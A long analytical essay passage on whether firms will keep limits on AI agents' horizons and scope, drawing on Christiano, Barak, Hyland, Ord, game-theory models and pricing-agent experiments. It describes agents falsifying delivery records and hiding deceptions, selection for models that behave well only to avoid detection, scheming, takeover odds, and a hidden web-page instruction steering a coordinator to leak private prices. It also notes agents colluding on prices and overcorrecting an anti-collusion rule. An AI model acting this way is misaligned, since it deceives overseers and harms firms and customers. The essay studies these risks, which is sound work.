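Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that the ability to process information matters less in jobs with long horizons. Christiano considered this the weakest part of the essay. The executives were still unusually able, their work also depends on experience and on abilities that the test didn't measure, and boards don't always choose the best candidate. The data also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence of what an ability far above it would be worth.

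The point about chaos is stronger, though some things remain predictable for a long time. One reader objected that resources and technology accumulate, and that economic growth has followed a trend for generations. Barak replied that a simple rule usually captures the predictable part best, and people can follow a simple rule as well as an AI can. An oven maker can know without a detailed forecast that a second supplier will be useful in five years, but it needs someone who cares about year five. The argument therefore supports Carlsmith's division of labor, in which managers hold the long-term goal and agents have short-term ones, but it doesn't support a firm in which nobody looks past the current month.

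Barak and Edelman add that long-term goals are hard to train. In reinforcement learning, if the reward comes only after many steps, most attempts may fail before earning any. With a 1 percent chance of a dead end at each step, 37 percent of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 0.004 percent survive 1,000. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a firm can't undo its dealings with suppliers. This obstacle looks smaller than it did in 2022, because METR has since measured growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete. However, agents may have learned much of this ability from shorter tasks and from rewards for intermediate steps.

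Barak and Edelman also argue that even if long-term AI turned out to be very capable, developers might be able to extract modules from it that are just as useful but have only short-term goals. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which took some inspiration from components of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself. Stockfish later beat programs of AlphaZero's type. They also note that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a complex system could explain a plan to a much simpler one. Christiano replied that extracting short-term modules currently looks extremely difficult, that it isn't clear how to do it even in principle, and that Stockfish isn't a convincing case. Barak agreed that the question was open, but suggested that developers may never need to extract anything, because if they train systems on short-term goals from the start, they only have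 to keep long-term goals from developing by accident.

### How training can lengthen an agent's horizon

Barak and Edelman asked whether anyone would want AI with long-term goals for its skill at planning. Christiano's main objection was that developers who want only good short-term work are likely to end up with such an AI by accident.

A developer can train an agent on its process or on its outcomes. For a coding agent, judging the process means reading and scoring the code and the agent's reasons for it, without running the code. Judging outcomes means running the code, then measuring how much computing it uses and what users report in the first hour. Christiano thought judging only the process might handicap an AI by an unknown amount. Running an engineer's code is a very good way to find out whether it works, and it matters more when the engineer knows more than the person judging it.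 A firm that trains on outcomes could therefore have better agents than one that refuses to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the handicap with a method, MONA, in which the agent optimizes only its next step, but the overseer who approves that step looks far ahead.

Training on outcomes also rewards an agent for making outcomes look good. Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent on whether parts arrive on time, according to that day's delivery records, and the agent learns to mark late parts as delivered. A month later the factory runs short and someone finds the false entries, so the developer adds these cases to the training data with a penalty. The agent may then learn to keep honest records, or it may learn to avoid only those falsehoods that would be discovered within a month. In the second case, the developer has unintentionally lengthened the agent's horizon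 from a day to a month. Each later discovery can lengthen it again, until the only remaining deceptions are those that people never discover or can't correct.

Selection can have the same effect without any such training. If 95 percent of candidate models care only about today's score and cheat when they can, while 5 percent have long-term goals and behave well to avoid attention, a developer who discards the models that cheat is left with the ones that have long-term goals. Christiano also described a route closer to what Carlsmith calls scheming, in which a model happens to acquire a long-term goal during training and then scores well so that training won't change that goal.

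One participant in the discussion answered that firms have good reasons to prevent this, since using a deceptive AI is like employing a dishonest bookkeeper, which companies spend money to avoid. Another thought the harm would fall mostly on society, as with carbon emissions, because firms would train away the visible symptoms and carry on. In the delivery records example, the harm falls on the firm, since the oven maker itself runs out of parts. If an AI behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave, the harm falls on everyone, and a single firm that pays to prevent it gets only a small part of the benefit.

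Barak suggested judging every piece of work by a measure that people understand. For example, an AI engineer would have to claim that a change makes a website load faster, and separate AIs would write the change, test it and evaluate the result. Christiano liked the idea but doubted how far it would work. He compared people judging the AIs' arguments to novices supervising the senior engineers who build Amazon, and said that in real companies such supervision relies on trust that takes years to develop.

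The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Christiano agreed that short, well-defined tasks suit AI best, and thought that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could significantly delay when misaligned AI becomes deadly, though not forever. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent, and guessed a 40 percent chance of serious trouble with tampering if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

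### Many limited agents and the one that coordinates them

Hyland and colleagues start from the limit on scope and propose "bounded multi-agent systems", in which a planner, a coder, an information retriever, a monitor and other agents each have deliberately restricted abilities and permissions. The system as a whole can do things that no single agent can, as is already true of firms, scientific communities and living bodies.

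Some of the claimed advantages of bounded agents are commercial. A firm can send simple work to a small, cheap model instead of paying for a large one. It can train a specialist model further on private data without disrupting the model's other skills. It can also solve a new problem once with a flexible, expensive system and then store the solution as a routine for a narrow agent. An oven maker, for example, might use a general model to work out how to fill in a new customs form, then a small agent to fill in the next thousand. Because the small agent does the same job each time, the firm can measure how often it fails, how long it takes and what it costs.

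Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded system has less general capability for each unit of computing, but they consider the tradeoff well worth making because it lets people restrict harmful abilities and isolate failures. Communication, duplicated work and coordination can outweigh the savings from using specialists. Teams of agents do well on work that splits into parallel parts, but a single agent may do better when the work depends on keeping one context in mind or following one long chain of reasoning. Open-ended research and complex strategy may be hard to divide, and narrow specialists can fail when conditions change. For such work, they recommend using more general agents, but deliberately and with care.

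If a bounded system costs a firm 10 percent more and mainly lowers the risk of harm to other people, society may be better off while the firm loses customers. Unless customers or the law reward the firm for safety, the system's commercial advantages alone have to cover the extra cost. Hyland and colleagues don't claim that bounded systems are better in every case, and they acknowledge that the AI industry isn't heading toward their proposal by default.

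The greatest difficulty is the agent that coordinates the others. If it needs to understand every part of the job, see all the information and use all the tools, the firm has rebuilt the general agent one level up. A firm that wants to save effort will also tend to centralize. Six agents that deal with each other directly have 15 pairs to manage, and 20 agents have 190, while a central coordinator needs only 6 or 20 connections. The firm will then get more from the coordinator each time it gives the coordinator more access.

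A coordinator can make limits ineffective even when every other agent obeys them. Suppose the oven maker lets one agent read its private price records, another read suppliers' web pages, and a third send email. No agent has all three permissions of the lethal trifecta. But if the coordinator passes text freely among them, an instruction hidden in a web page can reach the coordinator and lead it to get the prices from the first agent and have the third send them out. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving coordinators narrow mandates, using several independent coordinators that check each other, and leaving safety-critical choices to people. These measures would help, but they take time and computing power, so a firm would be as tempted to drop them as any other limit.

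### When checking pays for itself

Dividing a long job into checked pieces stops an early mistake from ruining the rest. This commercial benefit is easy to calculate, and its size depends on how reliable the agents are.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model to explain METR's results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each hour of human work that a task contains. If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

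success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with an h of 10 hours completes a 20-hour task a quarter of the time and a 40-hour task one time in sixteen. It reaches 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

Suppose the oven maker wants a 40-hour job done, such as redesigning its parts-tracking system, and the agent starts over whenever it fails. It needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average, so the expected work is t × 2^(t/h) hours. If h is 10 hours, that is 16 attempts of 40 hours, or 640 hours. If the firm instead divides the job into eight 5-hour pieces and checks each before starting the next, each piece takes about 1.41 attempts on average, and the whole job takes about 57 hours.

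The table shows the same calculation for better agents. The last column gives the longest each check could take with the eight pieces still cheaper than the whole job, assuming that all checks take the same time and that an hour of checking costs as much as an hour of the agent's work.

| Task length the agent completes half the time | Work to finish the job whole | Work in eight checked pieces | Longest check that pays |
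|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 640 hours | 57 hours | Any length |
| 40 hours | 80 hours | 44 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 100 hours | 53 hours | 41 hours | 98 minutes |
| 400 hours | 43 hours | 40 hours | 22 minutes |

With the weakest agent, the firm needs fewer checks if it inspects each piece, about 11 instead of 16, because it would otherwise inspect many failed versions of the whole job. With the strongest agent, inspecting each piece adds seven checks and saves only two and a half hours of agent work. An hour of a manager's time probably costs much more than the computing for an hour of agent work. If it costs ten times as much, each check must take about two minutes or less to save money, so checking the pieces may cost more than it saves. The improvement from 10 to 400 hours is a little over five doublings, or about three years at the seven-month pace that METR first reported.

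These figures hold only if failed attempts run to the end and checks catch every failure. If the firm could notice each failure immediately, the weakest agent would need about 216 hours for the whole job and 48 in pieces, so the advantage of dividing the job would be smaller but still large. If every check missed one failure in ten, that agent would leave an undetected failure in about 60 percent of jobs done whole and 28 percent of jobs done in pieces. The figures also depend on attempts being independent, but an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail however often it tries. Some jobs also can't be divided into eight pieces that fit together afterward.

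The last column of the table applies when most of the time spent on a check goes to getting a manager's attention and explaining the situation. If checking time instead grows in proportion to the work inspected, working in small pieces is still slightly cheaper, even for the strongest agent, provided the firm would have inspected the finished job anyway.

A limit that a firm keeps only for reliability thus loses most of its commercial reason as agents improve, at least on jobs of a given size. But the best policy changes gradually. If a check costs c hours, the cheapest piece length s satisfies

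s(s + c) = hc / ln 2

If each check takes half an hour, s is about 2.4 hours when h is 10 and about 17 hours when h is 400. So when the agent can handle tasks 40 times longer, the firm should let it work only about 7 times longer between checks. On the 40-hour job, the firm should go from checking every couple of hours to checking about twice in total.

Firms will probably also give better agents bigger jobs. If h is 400 hours, a 1,600-hour job takes 25,600 hours of attempts when the agent does it whole and about 2,260 when it is split into eight checked pieces, the same ratio as before. The firm still has a strong reason to check, but each piece is now 200 hours of skilled work instead of 5, which a manager may find much harder to judge.

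Ord's model describes honest failures at a constant rate, so it does not cover limits that guard against theft or deception. An agent that rarely makes a mistake could still obey a hidden instruction in a web page or hide a false delivery record. The oven maker therefore has as much reason as before to keep private prices away from an agent that can send email. But a manager who looks only at the hours saved by checking will see less and less reason to keep any limit.

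## The view that limits last when they bind every rival

People who hold the third view point out that even if looser agents earn more, each firm may still prefer a market where everyone keeps limits to one where nobody does. If so, the erosion of limits is a collective action problem, because each firm still has a reason to drop its own. Firms have solved some problems of this kind, usually with the help of penalties or long relationships.

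### Two firms and two choices

In an invented example, two competing oven makers each decide every quarter whether to keep the limits on their purchasing agents. If both keep them, each earns $100,000 a quarter. If only one drops them, it buys parts more cheaply, cuts its prices and earns $110,000, while the other loses customers and earns $50,000. If both drop them, they lose the savings to price competition, still pay for their agents' mistakes, and earn $80,000 each. The last row of the table adds $20,000 to what mistakes cost a firm without limits.

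| What the firm does | Its profit if the rival keeps limits | Its profit if the rival drops limits |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps limits | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Drops limits, and mistakes are cheap | $110,000 | $80,000 |
| Drops limits, and mistakes are costly | $90,000 | $60,000 |

When mistakes cost little, a firm earns $10,000 more by dropping the limits if its rival keeps them and $30,000 more if its rival drops them too. Both firms therefore drop them, and each ends up $20,000 worse off than if both had kept them. Let T be a firm's payoff from dropping the limits alone, R from both firms keeping them, P from both dropping them, and S from keeping them alone. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, as it is here.

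When mistakes are costly, each firm does best by copying its rival. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes: both firms keep their limits, or both drop them. Which one they reach depends on trust. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the test. If a firm thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

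pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

When mistakes are costly, the firm does better keeping its limits only if p, the probability that its rival keeps them too, is above one half. If mistakes added only $12,000 in costs, the firm would need to be more than 90 percent sure that its rival would keep its limits, and if they added $28,000, more than 10 percent sure. Below $10,000 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above $30,000 the firm does better keeping its limits whatever its rival does.

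A more realistic model has the same three regions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two AI developers choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed, slower speed. If the leading model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. At low risk, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. At medium risk, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable, and at high risk only the safe pace is. Faster safety research lowers the risk levels that separate these regions, because a firm then gives up less growth by waiting for the research to keep up.

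Some developers talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers are weak evidence of an assurance game, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a general pause, but would then break it.

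This approach works only if firms would rather all keep the limits than all drop them. If each oven maker earned $105,000 without limits because the harm fell on other people, neither would want an agreement, and only an outside penalty could keep the limits in place.

### How large a penalty has to be

A fine deters a firm from dropping its limits when the fine times the chance of detection exceeds the gain. Suppose mistakes cost little and inspectors have a 5 percent chance each quarter of catching a firm without limits. The firm gains $10,000 by dropping its limits if its rival keeps them, so the fine has to exceed $200,000. If the rival has already dropped them, the gain rises to $30,000 and the fine has to exceed $600,000.

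A fine of $300,000 falls between these figures. It costs a firm without limits $15,000 a quarter on average, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Two firms will keep their limits if they trust each other to do the same, but once both have dropped them, neither will bring them back. A regulator can therefore use a much smaller fine if it acts before the firms drop their limits than if it acts afterward. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, give a similar but more general warning that AI systems may tip a society into a bad but stable outcome that is hard to leave.

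Fines also stop working once they exceed what a firm can pay. A company with only $150,000 risks losing at most $7,500 a quarter on average, however large the official fine, so it still profits from dropping the limits. More frequent inspection would fix this. If inspectors caught 25 percent of violations, fines just above $40,000 and $120,000 would be enough in the two cases, and the company could pay either.

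### When repeated dealing is enough

Firms can also penalize each other. Suppose each oven maker keeps its limits until the other drops them, and then drops its own forever, a strategy called a grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a firm gives to next quarter's profit compared with this quarter's. A firm that keeps its limits expects R/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that drops them gets T once and P in every later quarter, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping limits is at least as good when

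δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

When mistakes cost little, the minimum δ for restraint is 10/30, or one third. A firm with a δ of 0.9 values restraint at $1,000,000 and defection at $830,000, so it keeps its limits. A firm with a δ of 0.2, perhaps because it expects to go bankrupt soon, values them at $125,000 and $130,000, so it drops its limits. The threat to respond by dropping limits is believable because once both firms have dropped them, neither gains by restoring them alone.

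Meeting the condition makes lasting cooperation possible, but does not guarantee it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In most of these games, a fixed chance that the game would continue after each round served as the discount factor. They then estimated how people would behave in a game whose threshold is also one third.

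| Chance that the game continues | Cooperate at the start of their first game | Cooperate at the start of their fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 81% |

When the game has a 50 percent chance of continuing, the condition is easily met, yet half the players still defect after long practice. Inexperienced players hardly respond to the chance of continuing. Firms working out limits on AI agents for the first time may resemble these beginners, although managers think about their rivals for longer than laboratory players do. The oven makers also have more to lose from misplaced trust than the players in this game, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperate less when such losses are larger.

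### What makes developers likelier to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper. They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so firms can cooperate and still compete over everything else. Their test implies five ways to make cooperation more likely: increase trust, increase the benefit of mutual restraint, reduce the loss to a firm that shows restraint when others don't, reduce the gain from defecting alone, or make mutual defection worse.

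Liability and fines work through the last two. Customers can reduce the loss a firm takes when it keeps limits and its rival doesn't, which people who design penalties may overlook. If hospitals and other careful buyers stayed with a bounded oven maker, so that it earned $70,000 instead of $50,000 after its rival dropped limits, the firms would no longer be in an assurance game. With costly mistakes, keeping limits would then be more profitable whatever the rival did, so the firm wouldn't need to trust its rival to keep them too.

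Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers penalize those companies for their failures. Self-regulation has a mixed record. The US nuclear industry's inspection body has done better than the chemical industry's voluntary program, possibly because a government regulator backs the nuclear body. Askell and colleagues add that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage for whoever reaches the market first, and in many markets later entrants do better.

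Trust can also fall quickly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired more than 300 people in a game that lasted at least five rounds. Each round, a player moved one step with safe development or one and a half with unsafe development. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, but it increased the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. Players chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it less when they were ahead. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference. The researchers had planned to test the effect of risk, but they found the effect of opponents' choices only in a later, exploratory analysis. If that effect holds for firms, one visible defection could reduce trust by more than a moderate increase in fines could restore.

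### A race in which knowledge adds risk

The penalty and repeated-dealing conditions both depend on someone noticing when a firm drops its limits. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that some knowledge about rivals can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so when e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

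Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The model's formulas for this case and for two others give these chances of disaster:

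| Teams, enmity and μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams know everything, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e. With an e of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster to stay in front. A leader that knows only its own high capability has less reason to skip precautions, because it doesn't know whether a rival is close. The last row is an exception, since full knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skipping precautions helps a lot, though ignorance is still safer than either.

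The result depends on the highest-scoring team always winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model and found that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads decide the race. In their model, learning how far apart they are makes rivals compete less if the gap is large and harder if it is small.

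Teams in these models also choose their safety level once and can't respond to what others do. Firms that meet every quarter can respond, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress then makes restraint harder to sustain. The oven makers need to know whether a rival has kept its limits, not how good its agent is. An inspector could confirm that every order above $2,000 had a manager's approval without revealing how cheaply the agent buys parts.

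### Where the conditions weaken

Trust is harder when many firms enter. Suppose ten oven makers play the assurance game with costly mistakes, and a single defector hurts the others as much as the lone rival did. Each firm then has to be more than 50 percent sure that all nine others will keep their limits. If the firms decide independently, each must be about 93 percent likely to do so. Entrants also have less to lose. A newcomer might earn $10,000 under mutual restraint, $40,000 by dropping limits alone and $8,000 once everyone has dropped them. It would keep its limits only with a discount factor of at least 30/32, or about 0.94, while the established firms need only 1/3. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the number of actors is one reason cooperation on AI will fail. But in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't restart, the argument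 that firms will stop in time extends to any number of firms, provided each sees at once when another stops.

Hidden defection makes both conditions harder to meet. It lowers the chance of a fine and lets a defector collect T for longer. If rivals take k quarters to notice and respond, the repeated-dealing condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With a δ of 0.9 and mistakes that cost little, restraint survives a delay of up to ten quarters. If defecting alone paid $140,000 instead of $110,000, restraint would survive a delay of only three. Approval steps and budgets leave records that an inspector can check. A horizon limit trained into a model is much harder to verify, so agreements will probably protect scope limits better than horizon limits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators track AI models inside the companies before release, which would shorten the delay.

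Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, when firms have only moderate trust in each other, better monitoring can leave each firm with little to lose by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each waits for the other to go first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

One-off prizes undermine repeated dealing because later quarters can't make up for them. If dropping limits first would win an oven maker a single $1,000,000 contract, the required discount factor rises from 0.33 to 0.98. Askell and colleagues expect very rapid AI progress to have a similar effect on developers, since a firm that gets years ahead may not care how its rivals respond. Oven makers rarely face such prizes, so repeated dealing is more promising for firms that deploy agents than for the leading AI developers. A penalty could still work if it took the prize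 away.

Fines may not reach rivals abroad, and Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can relocate fairly easily. A government can still penalize foreign firms that sell in its market, which would cover most oven makers, but it has no such leverage over a foreign state developing AI for its own use.

States may also care about how well they do compared with a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race between economies this way and concludes that it is a prisoner's dilemma. The oven makers' assurance game with costly mistakes also becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if each side subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 50, defecting alone 65, mutual defection 30 and lone restraint 5. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the opposing argument, that the race is a trust dilemma because it raises the risk of war and of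 losing control of AI, which no rational state wants. Both arguments can be right at different levels of danger. In this example, mutual restraint becomes stable once mistakes add more than 35 to the cost of dropping limits, compared with 10 for firms that care only about their own profit.

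## Whether longer horizons and looser conduct earn more in experiments

Experiments with AI agents can measure whether a limit reduces a firm's earnings, which models with invented payoffs cannot do, because a researcher can change one limit and keep the rest of the setting the same. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of a horizon limit. The researchers had AI agents set prices against each other and varied the weight that each agent put on future profit.

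### Pricing agents with long and short horizons

Two agents sold the same product in a simulated market, and each unit cost them $1. Every round, both set a price, then saw their own sales and profit and their rival's price. They couldn't message each other, and nobody told them how customers would respond to a price. Both ran on a small open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their instructions gave each agent a discount factor of either 0.95, for a long horizon, or 0, for a horizon of one round. Each pairing had ten runs. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds if that hadn't happened.

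Keppo and colleagues compared the final prices with the competitive price of $1.47, at which neither seller can earn more in a single round by changing its own price. Two short-horizon agents ended at that price. Two long-horizon agents ended at $1.80, 22 percent higher, and a mixed pair averaged $1.62, 10 percent higher.

The simulation's demand function turns these prices into profits. If a firm charges p and its rival charges q, the share of customers who buy from the firm is

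share = e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − q)/0.25) + 1)

where the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Profit per potential customer is (p − 1) × share. With both prices at $1.801, each firm sells to 41 percent of customers and earns 0.801 × 0.408, or about 0.327. The profits in the table are a calculation of this kind, not results that Keppo and colleagues report. For the mixed pair, the calculation uses one run that they describe in detail, in which the long-horizon agent charged about $1.653 and the short-horizon agent about $1.602.

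| The firm's agent | Profit if the rival's agent has a long horizon | Profit if the rival's agent has a short horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 0.327 | 0.264 |
| Short horizon | 0.298 | 0.223 |

A firm earns more by lengthening its agent's horizon whatever its rival does: about 10 percent more if the rival's agent has a long horizon and 19 percent more if it has a short one. Yet when one agent has a short horizon and the other a long one, the firm with the short-horizon agent earns 13 percent more than its rival and sells to 50 percent of customers, while the rival sells to 40 percent. So the premise that looser agents earn more holds in this market, but the firm that keeps its agent's horizon short doesn't lose market share to its rival. Firms here could abandon horizon limits even if none that kept them had fallen behind. They might do so slowly, because managers of a firm with a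 short-horizon agent would see that they were ahead and might never try a longer horizon.

The long-horizon agent falls behind because it keeps its price up while the other agent charges slightly less and takes more customers. Against a rival price of $1.653, the most a seller could earn in one round is 0.301, and the short-horizon agent came very close to that. The long-horizon agent could have raised its profit for a round from 0.264 to 0.279 by cutting its price to $1.53. But if that cut had led prices to fall to the competitive level, it would have earned only 0.223 in every later round. By the repeated-dealing condition, an agent with a discount factor of 0 can't take part in a lasting agreement, so theory predicts that a mixed pair will return to $1.47. In the experiment, prices stayed above that level and both firms benefited.

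The incentive to lengthen an agent's horizon reverses if a firm cares mainly about its profit relative to its rival's. When only one firm's agent has a long horizon, that firm's profit is 0.034 lower than its rival's. If managers subtract only part of the rival's profit from their own, then whatever the rival does, a longer horizon is better when that part is below about 45 percent and a short horizon is better when it is above about 54 percent. Between these figures, each firm does best with the horizon that its rival doesn't have. In the oven makers' assurance game, concern for relative position made firms readier to drop their limits. It has the opposite effect here because a long-horizon agent's high price helps the rival more than it helps the agent's own firm.

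When both agents have long horizons instead of short ones, the two firms together earn 0.21 more per potential customer, but customers lose 0.29 in consumer surplus, which is what their purchases are worth to them beyond the price. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6 to 18 percent. Both firms earn most when both agents have long horizons, so only an outside force, such as competition law, would keep the limit on horizons in place. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators reviewing a merger should ask whether it would give formerly separate pricing systems the same objectives.

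### How far the pricing result carries

The result depends on the model. Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, running each pairing five times. Two long-horizon agents ended at $2.31, well above the $1.92 that would have maximized their joint profit, and lost many customers as a result. By the same calculation, each earned about 0.239. The mixed pair averaged $2.00. Each firm would have earned about 0.333 if both charged that price, and at least 0.28 if their prices were as far apart as the stopping rule allowed. With this model, a firm facing a long-horizon rival would earn more by keeping its own agent's horizon short.

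Two short-horizon GPT-5-mini agents made a different mistake. They ended up charging $1.05, barely above cost, and earned about 0.02 each. Even a seller that cares only about the current round should charge about $1.47. Some of the apparent gain from a longer horizon with this model may therefore come from avoiding an error that a better short-horizon agent wouldn't make.

The number and type of rivals also matter. Three long-horizon agents using the DeepSeek model reached $2.00, but with five agents prices never settled, and the lowest prices at the end averaged $1.51. Keppo and colleagues report this as 3 percent above the competitive price, but they use the competitive price for two sellers. Under the demand function, the competitive price for five sellers is about $1.31, so even the lowest prices averaged about 15 percent above it. When a long-horizon agent faced an older kind of pricing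 program that learns by trial and error, prices kept moving and ended only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level for two sellers. The long-horizon agent tried to hold a steady, higher price, but the other program didn't follow.

The study also tested a limit on scope. Both agents had long horizons, but only one had data on its rival's past prices. Prices averaged 7 percent above the competitive level instead of 22 percent. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent with the data settled at $1.55 and the agent without it stayed at $1.60, which works out to profits of about 0.277 and 0.248. The firm with the limited agent therefore earned less than its rival, and less than the 0.327 it would earn if its agent had the data. When the limit was on the horizon instead, the firm with the limited agent earned more than its rival.

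When Keppo and colleagues told two long-horizon GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04 and each firm's profit fell from about 0.24 to 0.02. Two firms that simply competed would have earned 0.22 each, so most of the loss came from the agents overdoing the rule. A firm could therefore lose far more from a loosely worded limit than it would from the limit itself.

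### Why a goal other than profit can raise profit

Even a firm that cares only about its own profit may do better with an agent that pursues something else. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, studied owners who reward managers for something other than profit, such as sales. This would reduce the firm's profit if rivals carried on as before. But rivals respond to how the manager will behave, and their response can raise the firm's profit by more than the manager's decisions reduce it.

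The demand function from the pricing experiment shows how this works. Two firms each have a unit cost of $1, and each agent sets the price that maximizes its firm's profit for the round, so both charge $1.47 and earn 0.223. One firm then tells its agent that a unit costs $1.10. The misinformed agent raises its price to $1.54, and the rival's agent responds by raising its own to $1.50. The first firm's actual profit rises to 0.232 and the rival's to 0.251. If the rival had stayed at $1.47, the first firm's profit would have fallen to 0.219, so the whole gain comes from the rival's response. In the mixed pair, too, the long-horizon firm gained and its rival gained more.

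The result changes when firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Two oven makers each use an agent to plan a production run. Every oven costs $100 to make, and the price in dollars is 1,000 minus the total number of ovens. If both agents maximize profit, each firm makes 300 ovens and earns $90,000. If one agent acts as though ovens cost nothing to make, its firm makes about 367 and the rival cuts back to about 267. The aggressive agent's firm then earns about $97,800 and the rival about $71,100. If both firms use such agents, each earns about $77,800. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firm with the more restrained agent does earn less than its rival.

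Whether a firm with a limited agent falls behind therefore depends partly on what firms in its market compete over. An agent that holds back from cutting prices helps its rival, which can then charge more too, but an agent that holds back on production loses sales to its rival. Firms racing to build factories or data centers are closer to the production case than to the pricing experiment.

Delegation works by changing rivals' plans, so rivals must be able to see the agent's goal or work it out from what the agent does. They must also expect the goal to last, so a goal trained into the model or confirmed by an outside inspector would be more convincing than a line in the agent's instructions.

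Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that these examples aren't unusual. In almost every strategic setting they considered, a player whose goal differs somewhat from its true payoff can end up with a higher payoff, provided others can observe the goal. Markets that select firms by profit, as in Alchian's account, would then leave agents whose goals differ from simply maximizing profit. These goals could make them more cautious or more aggressive than profit maximizers, depending on how rivals respond. This weakens the idea that competition always favors the agent with the fewest limits, but it gives no general reason to expect limited agents to win.

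Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, apply this reasoning to AI. An owner can shape a human manager's preferences only so far, but a firm can in principle choose an AI agent's quite freely. They describe a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. Each side usually wants an agent that is less desperate to reach a deal. If a part costs a supplier $60 to make and is worth $100 to an oven maker, any price in between benefits both. But if the oven maker's agent refuses to pay more than $70 and the supplier's agent refuses to take less than $90, there is no deal and the firms lose the whole $40 they could have shared. Hadfield and Koh call this possibility a race to the bottom. They also warn that researchers know little about how stable AI agents' preferences are, and a firm can't gain by committing its agent to a goal that the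 agent doesn't keep.

### What training for short horizons costs

The agents in the pricing experiment got their horizons from their instructions, whereas MONA builds a short horizon into an agent's training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it until the end of the episode:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step and γ is the discount factor. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind set γ to 0 and add a score for the overseer's approval, so the agent can carry out a long plan only if the overseer can see in advance that each step is good.

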